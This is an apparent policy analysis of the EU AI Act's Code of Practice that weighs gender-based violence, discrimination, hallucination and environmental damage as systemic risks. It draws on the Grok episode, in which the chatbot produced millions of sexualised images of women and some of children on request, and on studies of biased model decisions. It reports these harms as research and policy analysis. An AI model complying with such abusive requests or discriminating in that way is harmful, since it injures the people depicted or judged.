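In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

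Three organisations sorted samples of these images. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample from an estimated 4.6 million images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed*, a report by Bouchaud (2026) for the research group AI Forensics, used a Google model to classify the images.

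| Count | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41 percent were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65 percent were sexualised images of women, men or children, which implies about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women |

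The Center's share is higher partly because the Center also counted men and children and used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the counts measured consent, and some users had asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves. The number of non-consensual images is therefore lower than these totals by an unknown amount, though even a large correction would leave hundreds of thousands.

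The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum. The Center's category also differs from the legal definition of such material, since it could include an image of a child in swimwear.

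Bouchaud gives the best account of who the targets were. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures, so most victims were probably ordinary users or people with a small following. The women's median apparent age was 22.5, against 31.5 for the men. Among users who requested images and had a face in their profile picture, 83 percent appeared male, and first names gave almost the same share. Most profiles had neither a face nor a recognisable name, and software guessed the ages and genders.

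About 2 percent of the images in that sample showed people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal clothing. In most of the other examples involving minors, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as showing her as a ballerina. Men then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same picture, and Grok complied. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse imagery, reported that people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

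X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that even paying users could no longer ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restriction didn't cover Grok's own app or website. In February Reuters reporters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people in them had not consented. In June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one elected American politician, were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

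Authorities in several countries opened cases, and the main ones are unresolved:

- The European Commission is investigating X under the DSA and had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law had mentioned Grok as a risk.
- French investigators searched X's Paris offices. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the French case concerns alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge also connect it with Grok. In May the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation.
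- The British media regulator Ofcom opened a case on 12 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. In October it moved to the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, and narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open.
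- Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X on 23 November. They allege that Grok's makers chose weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, and that xAI's reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children were so incomplete that it couldn't act on 90 percent of them, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026).

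Grok has also led to private lawsuits. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over fake sexual images and a video that appears to show her being drugged for a sexual assault. Her lawyers call it the first case to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). xAI has sued a user whom it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). SpaceX put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents.

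None of these cases is based on the AI Act's duties for model providers. But by signing the Code's Safety and Security chapter, xAI had agreed to consider non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material as possible systemic risks of any model the chapter covers. Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders generally can't see what a company concluded.

### What is known about prevalence

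The Grok counts cover one product over about two weeks, but women are the main targets in other data too. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge cite a study of downloadable AI models built to imitate particular people, in which 96 percent of the targets were women. Henkemeier and Goodger (2026) report in *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* that an estimated 29 percent of female politicians have suffered cyberviolence.

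These numbers measure different things. The 96 percent describes who the targets are, not how many women are affected. The 29 percent refers to politicians, who are unusually exposed, and "cyberviolence" includes threats and abuse that involve no AI. The image counts can't be converted into numbers of victims, because one woman may appear in many images.

To estimate the probability of harm, a provider would need to run a repeated survey of a random sample of the population over several years. The survey would have to separate AI-made images from real ones, and would still miss people who don't know that a fake image of them exists. Severity is easier to establish. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge cite research linking online gender-based violence to worse mental health, withdrawal from public life and, in some cases, physical violence.

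### The argument for listing it

Henkemeier and Goodger make the most direct criticism of the Code in a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They write that it "fails to classify gender-based discrimination and gender-based violence as systemic risks". They also object that nobody outside a provider reviews its decision until the AI Office reads the Model Report.

Henkemeier and Goodger want the EU to act when developers choose the data, train the model and release it. Their main reason is that by the time a platform deletes a reported fake nude, other people may have copied it. They also argue that AI-made abuse differs in kind from older online abuse such as stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), because it "manufactures harm at scale" and lowers the barriers to real-life violence.

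Schnidrig reaches a similar position from a wider survey of AI policies in 24 countries and seven international frameworks, including the EU AI Act. She found that most of them neglect technology-facilitated gender-based violence, even though she picked only countries with at least one AI policy that refers to gender equality. She recommends that governments make this violence a risk category in AI governance and require gender-responsive impact assessments. She compared the wording of policies and didn't test whether countries with better wording have less abuse.

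Some allies of this cause focus more on platforms than on models. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge consider the DSA the most promising tool because recommendation algorithms and online communities help the abuse to spread. They concede that chatbots outside the big platforms, such as ChatGPT, currently seem to escape the DSA's risk duties. *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh's piece for the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and calls on the Commission to do more. If he is right, a duty on frontier models would address only part of the problem.

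The argument about timing is good, and it applies to the Code better than to most laws because signatories must assess risks before release. It shows that a model-level duty would be useful, but Henkemeier and Goodger don't discuss the specificity condition.

### Older and smaller models can do it too

People were making fake sexual images of women well before the current models existed. Conger and colleagues cite research finding that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Hacker and colleagues cite fake nudes from less advanced models as a reason to change the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the current definition, however, the fact that less advanced models can produce these images counts against listing gender-based violence.

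One reply is that frontier models make the abuse worse in realism, volume and targeting. The evidence differs for each.

Realism has improved most in video and sound. Early tools typically pasted a face onto an existing video, whereas newer models can generate a whole scene from a photo, like the one in Asato's lawsuit. The gain matters less for still pictures, because older tools already made convincing enough ones, and because a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it's fake.

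The Grok episode suggests that access and publicity drove the volume of images. The number of images rose about fourteenfold within days, which Conger and colleagues attribute to Musk's posts. They don't mention any improvement in the model. The number then fell when X began to charge. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". Distribution and integration are features of the product, but ease of use depends partly on the model's capability, because the model has to understand a casual request and edit the photo in a single step.

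Frontier models probably help abusers most with targeting. Finding a person's details across many websites, keeping up a false identity for weeks and adapting each message to the victim's reactions all require planning and tool use, which are among the skills that have improved fastest. But no study cited on either side of this debate has measured how much more an abuser can do with a frontier model than with an older one.

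Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could give matched groups an old model or a new model, each with as few safeguards as possible, or only a search engine. Each group would then attempt harmless versions of the abuse, with volunteers as the targets, while researchers recorded how long each task took and how often it succeeded. For child sexual abuse material, they would have to rely on indirect tests, because producing it is a crime in many countries, even for research.

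### Is the problem in the model or the product?

Another objection is that a model causes no harassment until a company builds it into a product. Much of Grok's harm came from a product decision to have the chatbot post its images publicly, under the victim's own photo. In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95 percent were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the author of the original post. In a private app, the chatbot could make the same image but wouldn't show it to the victim's followers.

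X's response in January shows what a model-level duty could add, although at first it seems to support this objection. Grok's account on X began to refuse requests for bikini pictures while the app and the website went on producing sexual content, so the safeguard evidently belonged to one product and not to the model. If xAI had trained the underlying model to refuse, or had filtered its output before it reached any product, the protection would have covered all three services and other companies' apps built on the same model.

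Only the developer controls some causes of the harm. According to Vergnolle, a recent lawsuit accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If that is true, companies that build on the model could not remove the material. The Code's first example of a safeguard is filtering training data. The developer also controls staffing. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

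The Code already partly addresses the gap between model and product. Signatories must consider foreseeable products, and those that run a product themselves must keep monitoring the model inside it. A company that owned both the chatbot and the social network could hardly have claimed that public replies were unforeseeable.

A chatbot may pass a request for a picture to a separate image generator, which could be too small to fall under Article 55. The Code counts a model's access to other AI models as a possible source of risk, so the provider of a large language model would still have to consider what the two could do together. Article 55 wouldn't apply if somebody used the small generator on its own, even to make large numbers of fake nudes.

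### Capability tiers fit it badly

Listing gender-based violence as a systemic risk would require capability tiers for it, including one that the model has not reached. This requirement makes little sense for still images, because a model that can edit a photo convincingly can already make a convincing fake nude, and there is no higher level of the skill left to reach. The ability is also hard to separate from legitimate ones, such as showing a customer how a swimsuit would look on her.

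A scale is easier to imagine for other forms of abuse. A model might reach the first tier if it can make convincing sexual images from a single photo, the second if it can make video with a matching voice, and the third if it can keep up a campaign against one person for weeks without human help. Companies grade cyber skills in a similar way. Measure 4.1 also allows tiers to reflect a model's tendencies and estimates of risk, so a signatory could combine what the model can do with how often it complies with abusive requests.

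For images, the rate of compliance is more useful, but it has to be combined with the number of requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that three million images appeared in eleven days. A filter that stopped 99 percent of them would still have let 30,000 through. A provider with few users could accept a failure rate that would be disastrous on X. The Code already allows such rates for unlisted risks, so the objection is a reason to change Measure 4.1 if gender-based violence is added to the list, but it doesn't show that the harm isn't systemic.

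### Testing it against the legal definition

Two of the three essential characteristics are fairly easy to show. The impact can spread through the value chain, since one model can serve a social network, an app and any number of outside developers. The impact on the Union market is also likely to be significant if that phrase includes effects on fundamental rights. The Grok counts don't include the number of victims who lived in the EU. If one in twenty of the estimated three million images showed someone living there, that would be 150,000 images in eleven days, each affecting somebody's privacy and dignity. If the impact on the market has to be economic, the case is weaker and would have to rest on consequences such as women giving up public or professional work.

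Specificity decides the matter, and the answer depends on both the reading and the form of abuse.

| Form of abuse | Category reading | Level reading | Shared-capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still sexual images of real people, including children | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
| Invented sexual video, or a cloned voice | Fails | Could pass, if tests show a marked increase | Passes |
| Large numbers of messages tailored to one victim | Fails | Could pass, if tests show a marked increase | Passes |
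| Stalking or harassment that an AI agent carries out largely by itself | Fails, unless automated stalking is its own kind of harm | Likeliest to pass, but untested | Passes |

The level reading fits the Act best, and under it fake nude photos, the most visible harm, have the weakest case as a systemic risk. They are common and well documented, but older models can make them nearly as well. The forms of gender-based violence that probably depend most on advanced capabilities have the least evidence behind them. A provider that looked only at NCII, because Appendix 1.1 names it, could dismiss gender-based violence as a whole after examining only the form that is easiest to argue against.

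The Grok episode does little to fill this gap. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok's makers ignored industry safety standards. If so, Grok differed from its rivals in its safeguards, but under the level reading, models should be compared before safeguards are applied. A model's reach could change the result for still images, but only if popularity counts towards specificity, which the Act does not settle.

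Several of the contributing characteristics clearly apply. The images appeared faster than X reacted, and victims can't get the copies back. The sixth characteristic, that a few people can cause disproportionate harm, fits less well. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, who made fewer than three each on average. Thousands of people who each make two or three pictures would be harder to ban than a small group of determined abusers.

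### Three ways to change the Code

Critics who want gender-based violence in the Code could be asking for a fifth listed risk, a wider definition of harmful manipulation, or a new example in Appendix 1.1. These changes would place very different duties on a provider.

Adding gender-based violence as a fifth specified risk would have the greatest effect. Every signatory would have to carry out the full assessment, though a company whose model produces only text could deal with images briefly. Outside evaluators would get free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model was no riskier than a safe comparison model. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators. That promise would be valuable here because Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research on X, and AlgorithmWatch says X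 blocked its work on sexual images. A court dismissed Musk's lawsuit, and the case is now under appeal.

Listing all gender-based violence would be legally difficult because the Code can't add to the Act, and some of the harms covered would fail the specificity condition on the level reading. A narrower item could follow the wording on weapons and cyber offence, which refers to "significantly lowering the barriers" or significantly increasing the impact. It might cover models that significantly increase what an abuser can do to a chosen person through sexual imagery, impersonation or automated harassment. This definition would include the comparison the Act requires, but the drafters would need evidence that current models meet it, and they have little so far.

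A wider definition of harmful manipulation would drop the requirement that the target be a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker. Signatories already test whether their models can persuade and deceive, so they would extend those tests to long conversations aimed at one private person. The wider definition would cover impersonation, coercive messages and some blackmail. It would miss most fake nudes, because making a humiliating picture of a woman doesn't distort her beliefs or those of anyone else who knows it's fake. It would also cover every romance scam and dishonest sales pitch, unless the drafters kept a condition of scale. A limited version might cover manipulation of many separate victims who share a protected characteristic, which would include thousands of men using the same model against their former partners.

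Naming gender-based violence in Appendix 1.1 would demand the least of signatories and is the change best supported by present evidence. A signatory would have to consider it under the three steps of Measure 2.1, but could still decide that the risk is not systemic and would then not have to test for it. The benefit is that signatories would have to look beyond NCII and child sexual abuse material to harassment, impersonation and stalking, where advanced models may make more difference.

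xAI's case suggests that naming a harm in Appendix 1.1 might achieve little on its own, since both kinds of sexual image were already listed there when Grok began producing thousands of them. Since August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to demand the comparison of old and new models that a provider relies on to reject a risk, and the usage data behind that comparison.

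## Do discrimination, false information, environmental damage or concentrated power qualify?

Signatories also have to classify harms other than gender-based violence for themselves. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) shows how long an unrestricted list can be. It sorts risks from 86 academic documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. Some, such as loss of control and weapons, overlap with the Code's four risks. Others include discrimination, economic disruption, environmental damage, concentration of power, governance failures and harm to non-humans, meaning both animals and any future AI that can suffer.

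The list is so long partly because Uuk and colleagues quote the Act's definition but count any large-scale threat to society, without asking whether it is specific to the most advanced models. They also include risks described in academic writing without judging how plausible each one is.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, used four categories drawn from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. These differ from the Code's four, which are also based on the Act, and don't include loss of control.

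On the level reading, which fits the Act best, a harm counts as a systemic risk only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse. It must also be large and able to spread through products built on the model. The Act doesn't require a harm to be measurable, but the Code requires model evaluations for every systemic risk, so a provider needs something to measure.

### Discrimination

When the drafters took discrimination off the main list in March 2025, CDT replied that risks to fundamental rights do come from high-impact capabilities. It cited as evidence the preprint of *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed twelve versions of five language models tweets in African American English and similar texts in standard American English, then asked the models about the writers without mentioning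 race.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

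CDT relied on the study's finding about model size. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, even though they produced fewer negative statements about African Americans when asked directly. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden prejudice.

This is the right kind of evidence for the specificity condition because the harm increased along with an ability. But the study's newest model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the trials were hypothetical, and the dialect was American.

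*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a different pattern in two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more requests when a user claimed to be Black, but almost none when the request only imitated African American English. Users who wrote in dialect got more negative content on subjects such as politics and religion. Haq and Saldías measured how a model treats its user, whereas Hofmann and colleagues measured how it judges somebody else, so both results could be right. Together, they suggest that bias isn't a single quantity that rises or falls with capability.

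#### Does bias grow with model size?

Much of the research on this question concerns implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations that a model shows even if it rejects the stereotype when asked about it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) introduced tests for it and found such bias, on average, in eight models. One test gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asks it to pair each with words like "wedding" and "office".

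Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, ran these tests on more than 50 models. The table shows average scores for three families of open models. Higher scores mean more bias. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion: 40% | 13 billion: 76% | 70 billion: 81% |
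| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion: 64% | 70 billion: 91% | 405 billion: 76% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion: 36% | 27 billion: 6% | – |

Hacker and colleagues cite this study as evidence that implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI families, but only Llama 2 shows a steady increase. Among OpenAI's models, the bias score fell from 99 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 59 percent for a version of GPT-4, then rose to 81 percent for GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o scored worse because it was smaller, which is the opposite of the pattern Hacker and colleagues describe. The scoring is also crude because it records the direction of the bias in each test but not its strength, so a slight bias counts as much as a complete one.

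Other studies also disagree about the effect of model size. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found a clear upward trend. In a model with 405 billion parameters, explicit bias was almost gone (a score of 0.03), but implicit bias was high (about 0.72). In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), all eight open models showed more implicit than explicit bias when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, and bias was close to zero when the question included that information. A provider could cite respectable studies for either conclusion about size.

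#### Newer tests in hiring

Hiring tests are closer to a real harm than word-association tests are. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs with one typically Black and one typically White name.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often and men 1.92 points more often. No later model significantly favoured White applicants or men. Most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that developers' training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

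A gap in favour of Black applicants or women is still discrimination. If a model screened a million applications from each group, a gap of two percentage points in interview rates would mean 20,000 fewer interviews for the disadvantaged group.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Every model gave men higher average salary estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap was $899.

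Part of this gap came from wording rather than names. The male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those ways. When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. The same change raised it in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

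Both hiring studies tested DeepSeek and Llama models, though not necessarily the same versions. The models tended to invite women more often in one study and to estimate lower salaries for them in the other. A provider that ran only one of these tests could conclude that its model favoured women or disfavoured them, depending on which test it chose.

Neither study shows whether the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were older or cheaper models, not the flagships that Article 55 is mainly aimed at. All were also released versions, so the results may not show how biased the models were before safeguards were added.

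#### Scale, spread and measurement

Bias spreads easily through products because many employers can use the same screening tool. Virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, according to Gao and colleagues. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims are unproven, and the case doesn't show that a frontier model discriminates more than an older one.

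Discrimination could also meet the market condition on its narrow, economic reading. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and that biased credit scoring limits who can borrow.

Providers have many tests to choose from. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions a survey of 144 safety evaluations that includes tests of social bias. He warns that many such tests are narrow and that some use unreliable questions written by models. But he also says that tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and every signatory must assess those risks. The main difficulty in testing for bias is choosing which decisions to test, because a model can look fair in one and unfair in another.

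Hacker and colleagues concede that the findings on model size are mixed but still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk. They argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. But the Act leaves open whether wider reach counts towards specificity, and they don't show that users trust frontier models more when hiring or lending. They also cite the Code's mention of discrimination, but the Code only requires signatories to consider it.

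A narrower claim would be easier to defend. Dialect-based discrimination would qualify under the level reading if a provider found that its newest model inferred ethnicity from dialect more accurately than its predecessor and treated people markedly worse as a result. Hofmann and colleagues found something like this in models up to 2023, but somebody would need to repeat their test on current flagship models.

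### False information

A model can spread falsehoods by mistake, such as when it cites a court case that doesn't exist, which researchers call a hallucination. It can also produce persuasive falsehoods, often because somebody asked for them. Models tend to make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they may also become more persuasive.

#### Error rates

Hacker and colleagues cite older studies with error rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. In ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 12.7 percent of o3's factual claims were wrong, against 4.5 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of the announcement had given 4.2 and 12.2 percent, respectively, just hours before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts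 some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Both versions show a large improvement, but the exact rate depends on how OpenAI measures it.

*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar decline in unsupported statements in conversations about stroke care. In October 2025, o3 made nine such statements and GPT-5 made two. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 made none.

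The decline isn't universal. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. This is a security problem because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. For five recent models, between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the packages they mentioned were invented, compared with 3.59 percent for the best model of 2024. The five included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result is weaker evidence about the most capable models. *HalluScore* (2026) used Arabic questions designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5 did best but still gave false answers to about a quarter of them.

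A low error rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on a set of factual questions:

| Answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model knew slightly less, but it gave far fewer wrong answers because it was more willing to admit that it didn't know.

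The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that separates what a model knows from its willingness to guess. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 27 has a rate of 10 percent (3 of 30).

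In current results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A weak model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations without making a model more capable, and a capable model can still guess too often.

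#### Fewer errors, more users

On the level reading, ordinary hallucinations fail the specificity condition because the most advanced models usually make fewer of them. But the total number of false answers can still rise with use. If the error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while use grows tenfold, the total doubles. As with bias, this increase supports counting hallucinations as a systemic risk only if reach counts towards specificity.

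Hallucinations meet the other conditions more easily. They can come from the underlying model or from the product built on it. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 17 and 33 percent for legal research tools from two large publishers. Some individual cases are also serious, such as ChatGPT falsely connecting a Norwegian man with the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues don't consider such a case systemic if it stays exceptional, but they argue that falsehoods on a mass scale can damage trust in the sources that courts and voters rely on.

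They see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act. A frontier model may state a false claim more fluently than an older model and support it with sources that look genuine, so people may be more likely to act on it. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested with an experiment that compares how often people believe the mistakes of older and newer models. A rise in belief would also have to outweigh the fall in errors. If errors drop by 80 percent, people would have to be five times as likely to believe each one for the same number of people to be deceived.

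#### Persuasive falsehood

Deliberate deception has a stronger case for counting as a systemic risk, because more capable models can be better at writing convincing lies and adapting them to the reader. When somebody uses these skills strategically on a large population, the Code already covers the harm as manipulation. Falsehoods outside that category include a fabricated scandal about a private person and fake evidence in an ordinary lawsuit.

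Even here, the link with the most capable models is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and instructions increased persuasion more than model size did. A provider would also have to test persuasion with false claims separately from persuasion with true ones, since a model that persuades people with good evidence isn't causing this harm.

### Environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the environmental damage from AI models qualifies as a systemic risk. Models use electricity in training and whenever they handle a request, and data centres often use water for cooling. Larger models typically need more computing and more water. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more energy for each answer.

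Environmental damage fits the capability test unusually well in one respect, because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities from training compute, and electricity use rises with compute. No study of bias shows as regular a relationship with compute. On the same hardware, training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes about a hundred times as much electricity as training one at 10^23 FLOP, the rule-of-thumb figure for counting as general-purpose.

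Hacker and colleagues don't say how much energy or water a particular model uses. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale, though every input is an assumption and not a measurement:

| Use | Assumptions | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the 10^25 threshold | Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling | About 8 million kilowatt-hours, once |
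| Answering requests | A billion requests a day at 0.3 watt-hours each | About 110 million kilowatt-hours a year |

That total, nearly 120 million kilowatt-hours, is about what 34,000 households would use in a year at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. At one litre of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, the model would also use nearly 120 million litres. A model trained with a hundred times as much compute would need about 800 million kilowatt-hours for training alone.

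These are large amounts for a single product, but it is less clear that they have a "significant impact" on a market of 27 countries. The climate responds to total emissions, while Article 55 makes each provider assess its own model, so every provider could truthfully say that its model made little difference even if the models together did serious damage. Local effects may be easier to show, for instance if one data centre takes much of the water in a dry region. But probably only damage in the EU counts, and many data centres are elsewhere.

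In the calculation, answering requests uses most of the electricity, so a model's popularity affects its total energy use more than its training does. A cheap model that answers ten times as many requests as a frontier model could use more energy in total. Comparing energy per completed task could change the result again, because a better model may solve in one attempt a task that a weaker one fails to solve in twenty.

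The link to capabilities is also open to challenge. Making and running a capable model takes electricity, while the Act refers to risks specific to what such a model can do. Halving the model's energy use would reduce the damage without changing its abilities, so a provider could argue that the harm comes from its hardware and power supply. Hacker and colleagues could reply that the definition requires only that the risk be "specific to" these capabilities, not that the capabilities cause the harm directly, and that nobody can currently build a frontier model without a great deal of computing.

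Environmental damage occurs even when everyone uses the model as intended, whereas most of the Code is designed for harms that involve an attacker or a failure, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The damage is nearly certain, so a provider has to estimate its size rather than its probability. Filters and refusals don't help much. The useful measures are more efficient chips, cleaner electricity, smaller models for simple tasks, and data centres in places with enough water.

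The value-chain condition also fits environmental damage poorly. Each app built on a model adds to the demand for computing, but the pollution comes from power stations and doesn't pass through the apps. The damage is easier to measure than any social harm, because a provider can read its electricity and water meters. If the provider rents computing from another company, it would need that company's data.

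### Hacker and colleagues' three verdicts

Hacker and colleagues chose these three cases to test the Act's definition, and they don't apply the specificity condition the same way in all three.

| Harm | Does it count under the Act? | Their reasoning on specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Evidence on size is mixed, but advanced models have more uses and more of their users' trust |
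| Hallucinations | Probably not | Error rates fall, though mistakes may be more convincing |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Advanced models use disproportionately more resources |

If wide use and trust are enough to make discrimination specific to advanced models, they should be enough for hallucinations too. People use the same models to screen job applicants and to look up facts, and misplaced trust is just as dangerous in both. If the condition instead requires the model itself to behave worse, discrimination has not been shown to meet it. Either rule is defensible, but including discrimination while excluding hallucinations means applying a different rule to each.

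The hiring tests show that some gaps have narrowed or reversed, and a tenfold rise in use would outweigh a fivefold fall in errors. Both points weaken one possible defence, which is that error rates have clearly fallen while bias may have stayed constant or grown, so greater use increases the harm from bias with no improvement to offset it.

Hacker and colleagues would instead ask how large the harm is, whether it damages groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade through connected systems. By these criteria, all three harms can be systemic, whether or not the newest model is worse than last year's. The criteria account for the harms in this section better than the current definition does, but the EU hasn't adopted them, so a provider can't be in breach of them.

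### Economic security and concentrated power

Appendix 1.1 of the Code also mentions economic security and the concentration of power, neither of which is among Hacker and colleagues' test cases. Uuk and colleagues treat them as two categories. The first covers damage to jobs, equality and financial stability, and the second covers companies or governments gaining economic, political or military power because they control AI.

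The economic harm could come from models replacing workers. Suppose a model can do most of an accountant's work for a tenth of the cost. Firms that adopt it hire fewer accountants and undercut firms that don't, until most have switched. If this happens in several professions at once, people may lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, while more of the income goes to the owners of the models and the computers.

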